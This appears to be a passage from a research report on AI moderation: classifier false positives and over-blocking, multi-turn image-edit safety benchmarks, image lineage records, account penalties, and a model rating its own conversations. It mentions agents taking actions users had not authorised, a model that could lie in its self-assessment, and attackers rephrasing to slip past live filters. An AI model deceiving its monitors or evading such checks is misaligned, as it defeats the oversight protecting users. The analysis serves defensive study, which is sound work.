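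The day after Fable 5's release, a writer asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic presumably did want to block some of those requests, so false positives didn't necessarily fall by 85%.

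In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic accepted more false alarms for a while. At the end of June, it added a classifier that blocked a newly reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but said the classifier would also flag more routine coding and debugging.

This over-blocking happened because Anthropic chose a wide margin, not because the filter tracks history. "What is protein?" can be blocked even as the first message in a conversation. But history could make the effects last longer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, someone who switches back to Fable 5 may trigger the filter again if the original request is still in the conversation. The checks also cover memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

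A false alarm can also cost money. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those its biology classifier stops. It says it does this in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

### Undoing a false flag

The simplest remedy is to let old evidence fade. In the running score above, a flag loses half its weight in about three turns. CUSUM can erase a mistake completely. With the earlier baseline of 0.22, a single mistaken score of 0.9 disappears after six turns that score 0.1. Yan and colleagues note that CUSUM also gives the shortest possible detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. Faster fading helps patient attackers as well as innocent users, so an operator has to decide how long old evidence should count.

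Expiry removes a flag altogether after a set time or number of turns. In transcript moderation, the user can sometimes remove a flag by editing the message that triggered it, as Anthropic suggests for Fable 5. Editing doesn't work if the provider keeps a separate record of the flag.

When a reviewer overturns a flag, the operator should also remove its effect on later scores. With a simple running score, this takes one subtraction. A system like DeepContext compresses the conversation into thousands of numbers and doesn't store the mistake's effect separately, so the operator must reset the state or rebuild it without the flagged turn.

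Milder responses reduce the damage a false alarm does before anyone finds the mistake. Mishra and colleagues suggest a gentle reminder in customer support, an extra identity check in a company's internal assistant, and a pause in an AI agent's tool access. A school's tutor could ask to see the student's own attempt instead of refusing to help. Fable 5 usually passes a blocked request to a weaker model, and this is much more useful than a refusal.

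When a system refuses a request, it can also offer an alternative it can provide. Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models had refused the originals at least some of the time, but they answered 263 of the new versions on every try. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* similarly recommends that, after refusing, a system acknowledge the user's view and suggest a constructive next step.

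Users can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's answers worse, without notice, when people asked for certain help with developing advanced language models. After a backlash, it made the intervention visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Fable 5 now tells users when another model takes over and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. Telling users exactly which signals set off the alarm would help attackers avoid those signals, so Mishra and colleagues distinguish between what users should see and what operators need for an audit.

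An appeal should lead someone to reconsider the particular case. Fable 5's feedback button lets users report a mistaken block, and Anthropic uses the reports to improve its classifiers, but it doesn't promise on its help page to review each one. Even a fair appeal may come too late for the designer with a poster due tonight. A warning that lets the work continue would be more useful. Appeals matter more when a flag can count towards suspending an account, because the user can't fix that by starting a new conversation.

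## How can an image be moderated through a chain of edits?

Each step in a chain of edits has an input image, an instruction and an output image, and the output becomes the input of the next step. If xₜ is the image after step t, pₜ is the instruction and E is the editing model, then

xₜ = E(xₜ₋₁, pₜ).

The chain starts with x₀, which is either a picture the user uploaded or nothing, if the model makes the first image from text.

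Images are easier to moderate than text in one way, because the newest version of an image usually contains most of what earlier edits added. The tenth version of the war film poster still has most of the content from the first nine edits, including the smoke, the helmet and any blood, so a moderator can check much of the history from that version without storing anything. A chatbot's fifth answer usually doesn't repeat the first four, so a student who collects an essay in pieces may never get a message that contains all of it.

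If the editing model receives only the latest image and the new instruction, nothing else from the past can affect the output. A moderator that checks both inputs and the output therefore has all the information the model had. Earlier history can matter only for rules about something outside the image, such as where the image came from.

However, many products also give the editor the conversation. *Edit-R2* (2026) presents a method for training models on multi-turn editing, and includes chains whose first instruction sets a rule for all later edits. In one example, the rule is that only the object involved in each edit should be made of cheese. The image doesn't show this rule until an edit applies it, and the next instruction doesn't repeat it. GPT-Image-1 and an open model called BAGEL both failed to add the cheese sculpture this example required. When a product gives the editor the conversation,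 the moderator should read at least as much of it as the editor does.

Images can also lose details of the original gradually. *FreqEdit* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that two editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image, stayed reliable for only about five edits in a row. After that, people stopped looking like themselves and their skin lost its texture. Liao and colleagues think that each edit removes a little fine detail, which the model replaces with what is typical in its training data. When they sharpened or smoothed a photo before the first edit, the subject was deformed by the third. A long chain that starts with a photo of a real person could therefore end with a face nobody recognises. Their fix keeps more than ten edits stable, so better editors should preserve more of the original image.

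### What a check can see at each step

Before an edit, a moderator can check the instruction, the input image, and the two together. Afterwards, it can check the output and compare it with the input. These checks are stateless because none needs information from earlier requests.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for checks on prompts and on images. OpenAI wrote prompts to elicit forbidden images, then counted how many of the forbidden images each check would have caught.

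| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images generated | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, together they would catch about 97.1% of forbidden images in standard mode and 88.0% in thinking mode. The real figures are only slightly lower, so the checks mostly miss different images and running both is worthwhile. In thinking mode, the model reasons before it draws and often turns a bad request into an acceptable picture. This leaves fewer forbidden images, but the checks catch a smaller share of them.

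I'd expect the prompt check to do worse still on a chain of edits, where a typical instruction is "a little darker".

As with text, a good output check can stop gradual escalation, for example when each edit makes the soldier's wound slightly worse. If the check misses the first edit that violates the policy and the user keeps editing, the moderator can still catch the wound when the image is submitted for the next edit. If mistakes were independent, a moderator with a 12.7% miss rate would miss three times in a row only 0.2% of the time. But it would probably repeat its mistakes on nearly identical pictures, as in the earlier example of ten poster edits, and the user would already have the first violating image.

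False alarms persist for the same reason. If a check mistakes stage make-up for a real injury at edit 4, it will probably do so again at edit 5, even if the designer only asks for a larger title. Comparing the input with the output would show that the title edit didn't change the make-up. If a reviewer had already approved the make-up, the moderator could judge only the title. That requires a small piece of history, a record of what the reviewer approved.

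### What only lineage can show

Moderation can depend on facts that aren't visible in the image. Two pictures of a woman in swimwear may look much the same, even if one shows an invented person and the other began as a photo of the user's colleague. OpenAI's rules prohibit deepfakes that put real people in sexual or otherwise sensitive images. An image check may recognise a celebrity, but it usually can't determine whether an unknown face belongs to a real person. The image's lineage can show that the chain started with a photograph.

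It can also show who supplied the photograph. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, which is for developers working to prevent child sexual abuse material (CSAM), asks them to include the stable user identifier described earlier with image edits too. However, knowing who uploaded a photo doesn't establish who is in it or whether that person agreed.

An output can't show what an earlier edit removed. Suppose someone crops the caption "scene from a film" out of a picture of a burning street. The result may look exactly like a picture that never had a caption. A moderator needs the earlier version, or at least a description of it, to know that the edit removed the words that kept people from mistaking the scene for news.

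A chain of edits can start with an unsafe image and end with a safe one. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes chains that repair unsafe images in small steps. One begins with a nude figure and ends with a fully clothed person. Another begins with a person holding an insulting sign and tries to replace the insult with a positive message. A moderator that added up risk scores over either chain could flag the final image for content that is no longer there.

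The latest version of an image should count most under a rule about what the image shows, but earlier versions matter more when the rule concerns consent, origin or deception.

### Four-turn edits in UniSAFE

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether models that handle both text and images produce more prohibited images when the request is spread over several edits. The benchmark has 781 descriptions of prohibited images and requests each one in several ways. The model may get a single text prompt, an image to edit, or two images to combine. In the multi-turn version, it makes an image from text and then edits it three times. Because the target image is the same each time, the comparison between these methods depends less on how shocking the subject is.

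Ten models have results for both single edits and four-turn chains. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced a prohibited image.

| Model | Text prompt | Single edit | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| UniLiP | 60.5 | 36.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | 53.9 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
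| UniPic2.0 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 42.7 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 19.4 |
| SEED-X | 57.8 | 44.4 | 23.0 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 17.4 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the higher violation rates in multi-turn editing, but only the first four models did worse over four turns than with a single edit. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the two commercial systems, the difference was 2.3 percentage points, or about 18 of the 781 targets. The violation rates are averages across three language-model judges, and one of them, GPT-5 nano, found slightly fewer violations over four turns than with a single edit for both systems. This is weak evidence that a chain of edits gets past commercial safeguards more often than a single edit does.

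The other eight models are open, and none appeared to have a working safety filter. Their average violation rate fell from 47% with a single edit to 37% over four turns. Lee and colleagues suspect that these models often misunderstand complicated instructions and produce something harmless by accident. If they are right, the violation rate could rise as the models get better at editing.

The judges' average scores matched human ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.96 across 20 combinations of model and task. The judges were told to base their decisions on the final image and use the earlier ones only for reference, so every failure they counted was an image they considered visibly prohibited. A good enough output check could have stopped each one without any history, so the failures are evidence of weak output checks at least as much as of missing history.

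UniSAFE also can't measure the main benefits of lineage. In the four-turn task, the model makes the first image itself, so the task doesn't test uploads such as a photo of a colleague. The benchmark has no harmless chains, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. The people who checked the judges had to count prohibited content as a violation even if it was in a cartoon style or had an educational purpose, so the war film poster might well be a violation too.

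To test fairly whether edit history helps moderation, as in the test described earlier for conversations, researchers would need harmless chains of edits that resemble the harmful ones, such as a poster that gets darker and bloodier but stays within the rules.

### When the instruction is harmless and the image isn't

In a chain of edits, a harmless instruction often comes with an image that already breaks a rule. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how editing systems handle this. Its benchmark, EditSafetyBench, has 330 safe and 330 unsafe images in 11 categories of risk, including violence, hate, sexual content and politics. It pairs every image with the same nine instructions, giving 5,940 requests per system. Three instructions are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three ask for a safer picture, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three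 ask for a more harmful one.

Yang and colleagues tested three commercial services (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen) and an open version of Qwen that they ran themselves. The open version refused nothing. The table shows how often the Google and OpenAI services refused.

| Instruction | Image | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6% | 6.8% |
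| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Make it safer | Unsafe | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Make it more harmful | Safe | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Make it more harmful | Unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% |

When the instruction was harmful, the image made almost no difference to the refusal rate. With a neutral instruction, an unsafe image raised the refusal rate by about 14 to 16 percentage points, so both services consider the image, but much less than the text. They still allowed about three quarters of neutral edits to unsafe images.

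Even the text checks may be shallow. OpenAI's service refused every request with one of the harmful instructions and allowed a third of the requests with another, although OpenAI's own moderation model gave the two instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that certain keywords trigger refusals.

The paper also describes Alibaba's service as following the same pattern at a lower level, but the reported figures show the opposite. The service blocked 2.1% of harmful edits to safe images and 12.0% of neutral edits to unsafe ones, so the image mattered more than the instruction.

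Some of the neutral edits should have gone through. The categories come from OpenAI's 2022 policy, which restricted pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and protests. Allowing someone to brighten a photo of a protest isn't a moderation failure under most current rules. OpenAI's service allowed 70.4% of edits to the unsafe political images and Google's allowed 34.8%, but the gap could reflect different policies rather than different accuracy. Yang and colleagues count these refusals as a good thing, but concede that the right answer is debatable because the unsafe content already exists.

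The results for sexual images are more informative, because all three companies prohibit such content. OpenAI's service allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images in this category but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hateful images, the rates were 65.9% and 68.1%, so it was no stricter with the unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two categories to the long history of nudity detectors. A service can evidently examine input images when it has a good classifier for the category.

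Worryingly, both services also refused about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe image safer. If a moderator flagged the designer's poster for gore, the designer might ask the editor to blur the wound and be refused again.

Harmless pictures on sensitive subjects caused more false alarms than ordinary photos did. For neutral and safety-improving edits to the benchmark's safe images, the false-positive rates were about 10.9% for Google and 7.0% for OpenAI. On 200 everyday photos, they were 3.6% and 0.7%. (The paper compares the everyday photos with higher figures, 14.0% and 11.5%, but those include edits to unsafe images.)

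EditSafetyBench covers only single edits. It records whether a system allowed the request but doesn't judge the output, which may be harmless even when the edit was allowed. Still, the benchmark's results suggest a weakness in longer chains. Once a forbidden image gets through, the next few instructions may be about brightness or cropping, and a moderator that relies mainly on the text is unlikely to detect the forbidden image.

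### How to keep an image's lineage

A service can record an image's edit history most easily while the image stays in its own system. For each version, an edit log can store an identifier, the parent image's identifier, the instruction, the user and the results of any checks. The service can then recover the whole chain by following the parent identifiers back. If it also keeps the earlier images, a moderator can see what an edit removed, though storing them reduces users' privacy.

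A useful log can be very small. Let bₜ be 1 if any uploaded photograph has gone into image t, and 0 otherwise. If uₜ is 1 when the user adds an uploaded photograph at step t, then

bₜ = max(bₜ₋₁, uₜ).

This single value would distinguish a picture based on a colleague's photo from one of an invented person, even after twenty edits. It would also stay at 1 if the uploaded photo showed a dog, so it makes more sense as a reason to apply the rules about real people than as a reason to block anything.

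The log becomes less useful when the file leaves the service. Suppose the designer downloads the poster and sends it to the director, who posts it online, takes a screenshot of the post and uploads the screenshot to a new session. The service now needs a way to connect the screenshot to the log. An ordinary cryptographic hash won't work, because changing even one byte of the file changes the hash.

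The C2PA manifests described at the start of this report travel with the image file. Besides listing an image's ingredients, a manifest can record actions such as cropping and whether the image came from a camera or a generative model. It can also include small previews of the ingredients, which may show what an edit removed. The manifest is signed and contains a cryptographic hash of the image, so a moderator can detect later changes to the manifest or the image. A program that supports C2PA adds a new manifest when it edits the image and can keep the old ones, so the edit history can be preserved even when the image passes between different companies' tools.

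A valid signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that every statement in it is true or that a person in the photo consented.

An invisible watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels. OpenAI adds one to the output of ChatGPT Images 2.0 and has internal tools to help assess whether its products made a particular image. A watermark can usually hold very little information, such as an identifier that the service can look up in its log. Without such an identifier, it may reveal only which company's product made the image. If the company marks both edited photos and fully generated pictures, the watermark alone can't distinguish an edited photo of the real colleague from a generated picture of the invented person. OpenAI calls its watermark robust, but its system card gives no error rates.

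A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays similar when a picture changes only slightly. Meta's PDQ, which OpenAI recommends to developers for finding known abuse images, reduces a picture to 256 bits. Software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ. If few differ, the pictures are probably copies of the same image, while unrelated pictures differ in about half the bits. Each fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so a service could store a billion of them in 32 gigabytes.

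False matches become more likely as the number of fingerprints searched grows. If two unrelated pictures had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, checking an upload against a billion fingerprints would produce one false match on average. Even a true match doesn't prove that one image was edited from the other. Two designers who start from the same stock photo may get matching fingerprints without having seen each other's work.

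The table shows what normally happens to each kind of record after the file leaves the service.

| Record | A website strips the metadata | Someone takes a screenshot | Someone makes large changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit log | Remains, but the file may not lead to it | Remains, but the file may not lead to it | Remains, but lacks the new changes |
| C2PA record | Disappears from the file | Disappears from the file | Continues only if the program supports C2PA |
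| Watermark | Survives | Often survives | May become unreadable |
| Perceptual hash | Still matches | Usually matches | May stop matching |

The methods work best together. In the director's screenshot, the C2PA record is gone, but the watermark may still be readable and could lead to the designer's edit log. If it isn't readable, a perceptual hash might find the same log, though with less certainty. Neither would help if the director uploaded the picture to another company's service without access to the watermark detector or the log. If the director had edited the picture in a program that keeps no records, those edits would be missing from every log.

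### What a better single-image check can do

For some rules, lineage adds little because the image alone is enough to show a violation. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, since possessing it is a crime in most countries whatever edits led to it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes hash matching against known images and a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn for finding new ones among uploads. Hash matching can't detect an image that nobody has reported yet, so the classifier matters most for newly made images.

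In November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier, free to vetted organisations. The company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

For every 100 images the old tool flagged, the new one would flag 52. If both sets contain the same number of abusive images, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Under the same assumption, at least 48 of the old tool's 100 flags were false.

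OpenAI made this estimate itself. Outside partners tested the classifier separately, using different measures. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new abuse images, which measures precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a detection rate. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier's accuracy.

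The classifier improved without using any history. One of the conversation detectors made a similar gain by reading earlier messages, with fewer false alarms and about the same detection rate. An operator with a weak image check may therefore benefit more from replacing it than from recording every edit. Smaller companies can do this fairly cheaply. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that Coop, its free review tool, now supports OpenAI's classifier alongside perceptual hash matching and a similar classifier from Google.

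The overall results hide a serious weakness in detecting abuse images of Black children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main detection signal caught only 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in OpenAI's report, so its false-negative rate was 2.5 to 4 times as high. Other developers of such classifiers don't publish comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs are better.

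As with text, a running score can't make up for a classifier that gives harmful content low scores. Hash matching could still catch the picture if someone had already reported it, but catching a new one requires a better classifier.

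## What do AI companies track across sessions and accounts?

Someone who gets a refusal from a chatbot can usually open a new chat and try again. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reports that Claude can end a conversation over harmful requests, but the user can start another one immediately. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly for the model's welfare. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that after testers showed signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat with Claude, they could still get detailed information about harmful substances by opening a new one.

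To connect the two chats, a company needs a record that outlasts the session, and it usually attaches it to the account. Claude keeps a background profile of each user that shapes its answers, but Common Sense Media points out that users can edit it, so it can't also serve as a record of violations.

### Strikes and Article 23

Social media platforms have kept such records for years. YouTube, for example, has long used strikes. A first violation normally earns a warning. After that, one strike stops a channel from uploading for a week, a second within 90 days stops it for two weeks, and a third within the same 90 days ends the channel. Each strike expires after 90 days. The score is a running count of unexpired strikes, and users can work out where they stand.

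European law requires something similar. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, obliges online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content. The platform has to warn them first, and the suspension must last for a "reasonable period". Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could see that it is illegal without any real analysis. The platform must decide case by case and consider at least

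- the number of illegal items within a given period,
- their proportion of everything the user provided in that period,
- how serious the misuse and its consequences are, and
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it.

The number and proportion of illegal posts can support different conclusions about an account. Ten illegal posts out of twenty suggest an account that exists to break the law, while ten out of 20,000 could be a news site's badly moderated comments. The platform also has to explain its policy in its terms and conditions and give examples.

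Article 23 probably doesn't cover a private chatbot. It applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information and spread it to the public at the user's request. An image generator with a public gallery could qualify, and so could one inside a social network, as Grok is inside X. Small companies are mostly exempt, as are services whose public feature is only a minor extra. Even on a platform that qualifies, a refused request isn't obviously content that the user "provided".

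The Act also lets companies set their own stricter rules, and its preamble gives child sexual abuse material as an example of where they might. So the penalties AI companies impose come mostly from their own terms.

### Warnings, pauses and bans

OpenAI added warning screens and temporary suspensions to ChatGPT in November 2026. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Users who ask for material that sexualises children see a warning and lose access for 24 hours, and repeat offences can lead to permanent removal, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports only that a temporary suspension "may" occur, so a warning may not always bring one.

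ChatGPT already blocked these requests. In its 2025 post on combating online child sexual exploitation, OpenAI also described a policy of banning users who tried to generate or upload such material and reporting them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The warning and the 24-hour suspension are new. Suspending users after the first attempt also prevents them from repeating requests until the filter misses one.

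OpenAI's rules on violence, announced two weeks earlier, depend on a count of sessions. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone, and if it ends several, OpenAI may pause the account, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. OpenAI also plans more cautious answers when a user's recent chats show signs of violence. This is milder than a pause, because a user flagged by mistake loses some detail rather than the whole service. The designer of the war film poster would much prefer the cautious answers, since a month of chats about battle scenes for the same film could plausibly lead to several being ended by mistake.

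OpenAI made the announcement on October 30, with the rollout starting in the following weeks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*. There is therefore no record yet of how often the pauses affect the wrong people.

An account can carry information besides violations. OpenAI estimates from behaviour and other signals whether a user is under 18, and it now updates that estimate as new signals arrive. An adult mistakenly placed in the teenage version can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. Constantin reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in severe cases in the third quarter of 2026.

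Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Anthropic doesn't publish a fixed scale of penalties, which makes its system more flexible than YouTube's three strikes and much harder for a user to predict.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company responds to suspected misuse. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to make spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the response, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop Claude from responding. Patterns of violations can lead to a warning or, if severe, account termination. Anthropic can also disable a single feature without closing the account. Before it released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it built a way to switch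 the tool off for accounts that show signs of misuse.

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to find patterns that no single conversation reveals. A model summarises each interaction, and a second pass checks the summaries for account-level problems. If an account has 1,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens each, 100-token summaries reduce the input to the second pass from 10 million tokens to 100,000. This pass could reveal that 1,000 unremarkable political posts all argue for the same candidate in the voices of different people. However, a summary may omit a detail that matters later.

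### How Claude rates its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic described a new source of account-level evidence, which it had been using since June. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude rate the safety of each conversation immediately after it responds. The system appends a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude fills in a compact form:

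- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request,
- what kind of harm it involves,
- how urgently a person should review it,
- whether Claude refused, and
- one sentence on what led to the assessment.

According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the user doesn't see any of this, and the system leaves it out of the conversation Claude reads at the next turn. Several details below also come from this article, whose main figures for Fable 5 match Anthropic's.

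The method takes the whole conversation into account with almost no reprocessing, because the conversation is still in the server's cache and only the instruction and the answer are new. 凤凰网 reports that the answer is about ten tokens long and that the method adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model. Ten tokens is seven or eight words, hardly enough for the whole form, so Claude presumably writes the explanatory sentence only for some conversations.

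Whether 2% is plausible depends on the length of a turn. If the instruction and answer together took 60 tokens (an invented figure), they would add 12% to a 500-token turn but only 2% to a 3,000-token turn. A programming agent that reads files easily uses 3,000 tokens in a turn, so an average below 2% is believable for traffic with many agents. The percentage would be higher for chats with short turns.

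凤凰网 contrasts this with safety systems that use almost a quarter of a model's computing power. That figure fits Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers but not their successor, which uses much less, so self-assessment isn't Anthropic's least compute-intensive check. Its advantage is that it covers anything that might violate the usage policy, from fraud to child abuse, while the classifiers look for only a few kinds of weapon.

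Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. The training counted only errors in the assessment, not the rest of the conversation, so Claude learned to rate harmful exchanges without learning to produce them. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using a valid format, choosing the right verdict, category and subcategory, correctly recording a refusal, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

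On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they equal detection rates only if the classifier is always right. If the classifier caught 80% of the harmful conversations, self-assessment would catch about 62% of them (0.80 × 0.78), plus any that the classifier missed but self-assessment flagged. Some of the apparent false positives might be such conversations.

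In a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at 1% false positives, 凤凰网 reports. (The 96% and Fable 5's 78% presumably come from different sets of conversations.) In another experiment, the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Detection in the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. This is encouraging because CRA-Net, the small network described earlier, did poorly on unfamiliar types of attack. A large model can already recognize fraud, so the training mostly has to teach it to fill in the form.

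### From flags to accounts

If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a 1% false-positive rate makes about 93% of flags wrong (see the section on false alarms). Anthropic therefore doesn't treat a single flag as proof that a conversation is harmful. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system groups the day's flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

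Grouping flags by customer helps because false flags are spread across many customers, while a serious abuser collects many real ones. A small customer with 200 harmless conversations a day would get two false flags on an average day. If mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 25,000. If 20 of the 200 conversations were harmful, the customer would get about 17 flags on average. A limit of ten flags a day separates the two cases very well, although about 40 in a million harmless customers of this size would still reach it each day by chance.

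It works much less well for a large customer. With 100,000 conversations a day, there would be about 1,000 false flags, so a limit of ten would catch every big company. Suppose one employee has 50 harmful conversations. Self-assessment flags about 39 of them, but nobody would notice, because the number of false flags already varies by around 30 from day to day. An operator faces the same choice between number and proportion as a platform under Article 23, and neither is good enough for large customers. The priority score helps, because high-risk flags should be far rarer. The identifier that OpenAI asks developers to send for each end user also helps, because it allows flags to be counted by user instead of across the whole account.

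Assuming that wrong flags are independent is also too optimistic, because the same customer can trigger the same error repeatedly. If the system wrongly flags 20% of conversations about war films, a film studio that has 200 such conversations a day would get 40 flags and be on the reviewers' list every morning. The remedy is to record the customer's legitimate work, which self-assessment can then take into account. For an authorised security test, an administrator adds a note to the instruction naming the software the customer may probe for weaknesses, and Claude stops flagging work on that software but continues to flag attacks on anything else.

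Self-assessment has found cases that other tools missed, according to both Anthropic and 凤凰网. In one case, an API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. In September, the method led to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate scams in which the criminal first wins the victim's trust, often through a fake romance. These cases show that self-assessment finds some misuse, but not how much it misses. The 100,000 violations may also include requests that Claude refused, since the form records refusals separately.

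### Can a misled model judge itself?

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that the model rating the conversation is the same one that has just been persuaded to cooperate. A small moderation model may understand less, but it is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model. Self-assessment assumes that the main model will see past the attacker's framing when it briefly reflects on the conversation. If it doesn't, both the answer and the rating fail.

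*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a study of older models, found that they often answer requests they correctly identify as harmful. This happened in up to 30% of cases for Claude 3.7 and more than half for Mistral Large. The result shows a weakness in the models' refusals, but it is encouraging for self-assessment, because a model that identifies a request as harmful can still report it even after answering. Anthropic also trains the rating separately from the answer, so a trick that works on one won't automatically work on the other.

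The study asked models about requests, however, and a long deception is harder to judge. If an attacker spends twenty turns presenting a stolen database as a training exercise, Claude may sincerely rate the conversation as one. An outside moderator that reads the same turns could also be fooled, so O'Shei's isolation is only partial for any moderator that uses the history. A stateless check is more isolated because it never reads the cover story, but it also can't recognise a genuine exercise.

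Researchers could measure how much the shared context matters by taking conversations in which an attack succeeded and having Claude rate each one within the conversation itself. They would then give the same transcripts and instruction to a fresh copy of the same model. If the fresh copy flagged many more, the objection would be right in practice. If the two agreed, the remaining misses would come from limited ability rather than from self-judgement. The 78% figure can't settle this, because ordinary misuse includes many plain requests that involve no deception.

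Self-assessment has two further weaknesses that don't depend on clever users. Claude learned its ratings from a stronger model, so it probably inherited that model's blind spots. A model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also lie in its self-assessment. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment has caught agents taking actions the user hadn't authorised, but those agents rated themselves honestly.

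O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment for subtle cases and fixed controls that a model's reasoning can't override. Anthropic describes the ratings as preliminary and the method as an additional layer, which is compatible with that expectation.

### Blocking now or reviewing later

Self-assessment worked poorly as a live filter when Anthropic tested it, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports. If each attacker had one try and the filter stopped 78% of otherwise successful attacks, the rate would have fallen to about 17%.

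According to the article, a live block shows attackers which message triggered it, and they rephrase until something passes. If a filter misses 22% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%. The 78% catch rate comes from a different measurement than the attack tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that retrying could account for much of the gap.

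When a company reviews conversations later, the attacker still gets an answer, doesn't know the conversation was flagged, and has no reason to change a method that seems to work. The reviewer can see the whole day's activity and spend an hour on it. False flags also do less harm, because dismissing one takes only the reviewer's time.

The catch is that the harmful answer has already gone out. Suppose an account makes 100 harmful requests a day that the model would answer. A live filter that stops 78% lets 22 through every day for as long as the account exists, so by the fifth day 110 have passed. A nightly review that closes the account after the first day lets 100 through and then none. With both, the total is 22. (All of this is optimistic about the review, which might need several nights, and about the filter, whose rate would drop as the attacker learned.)

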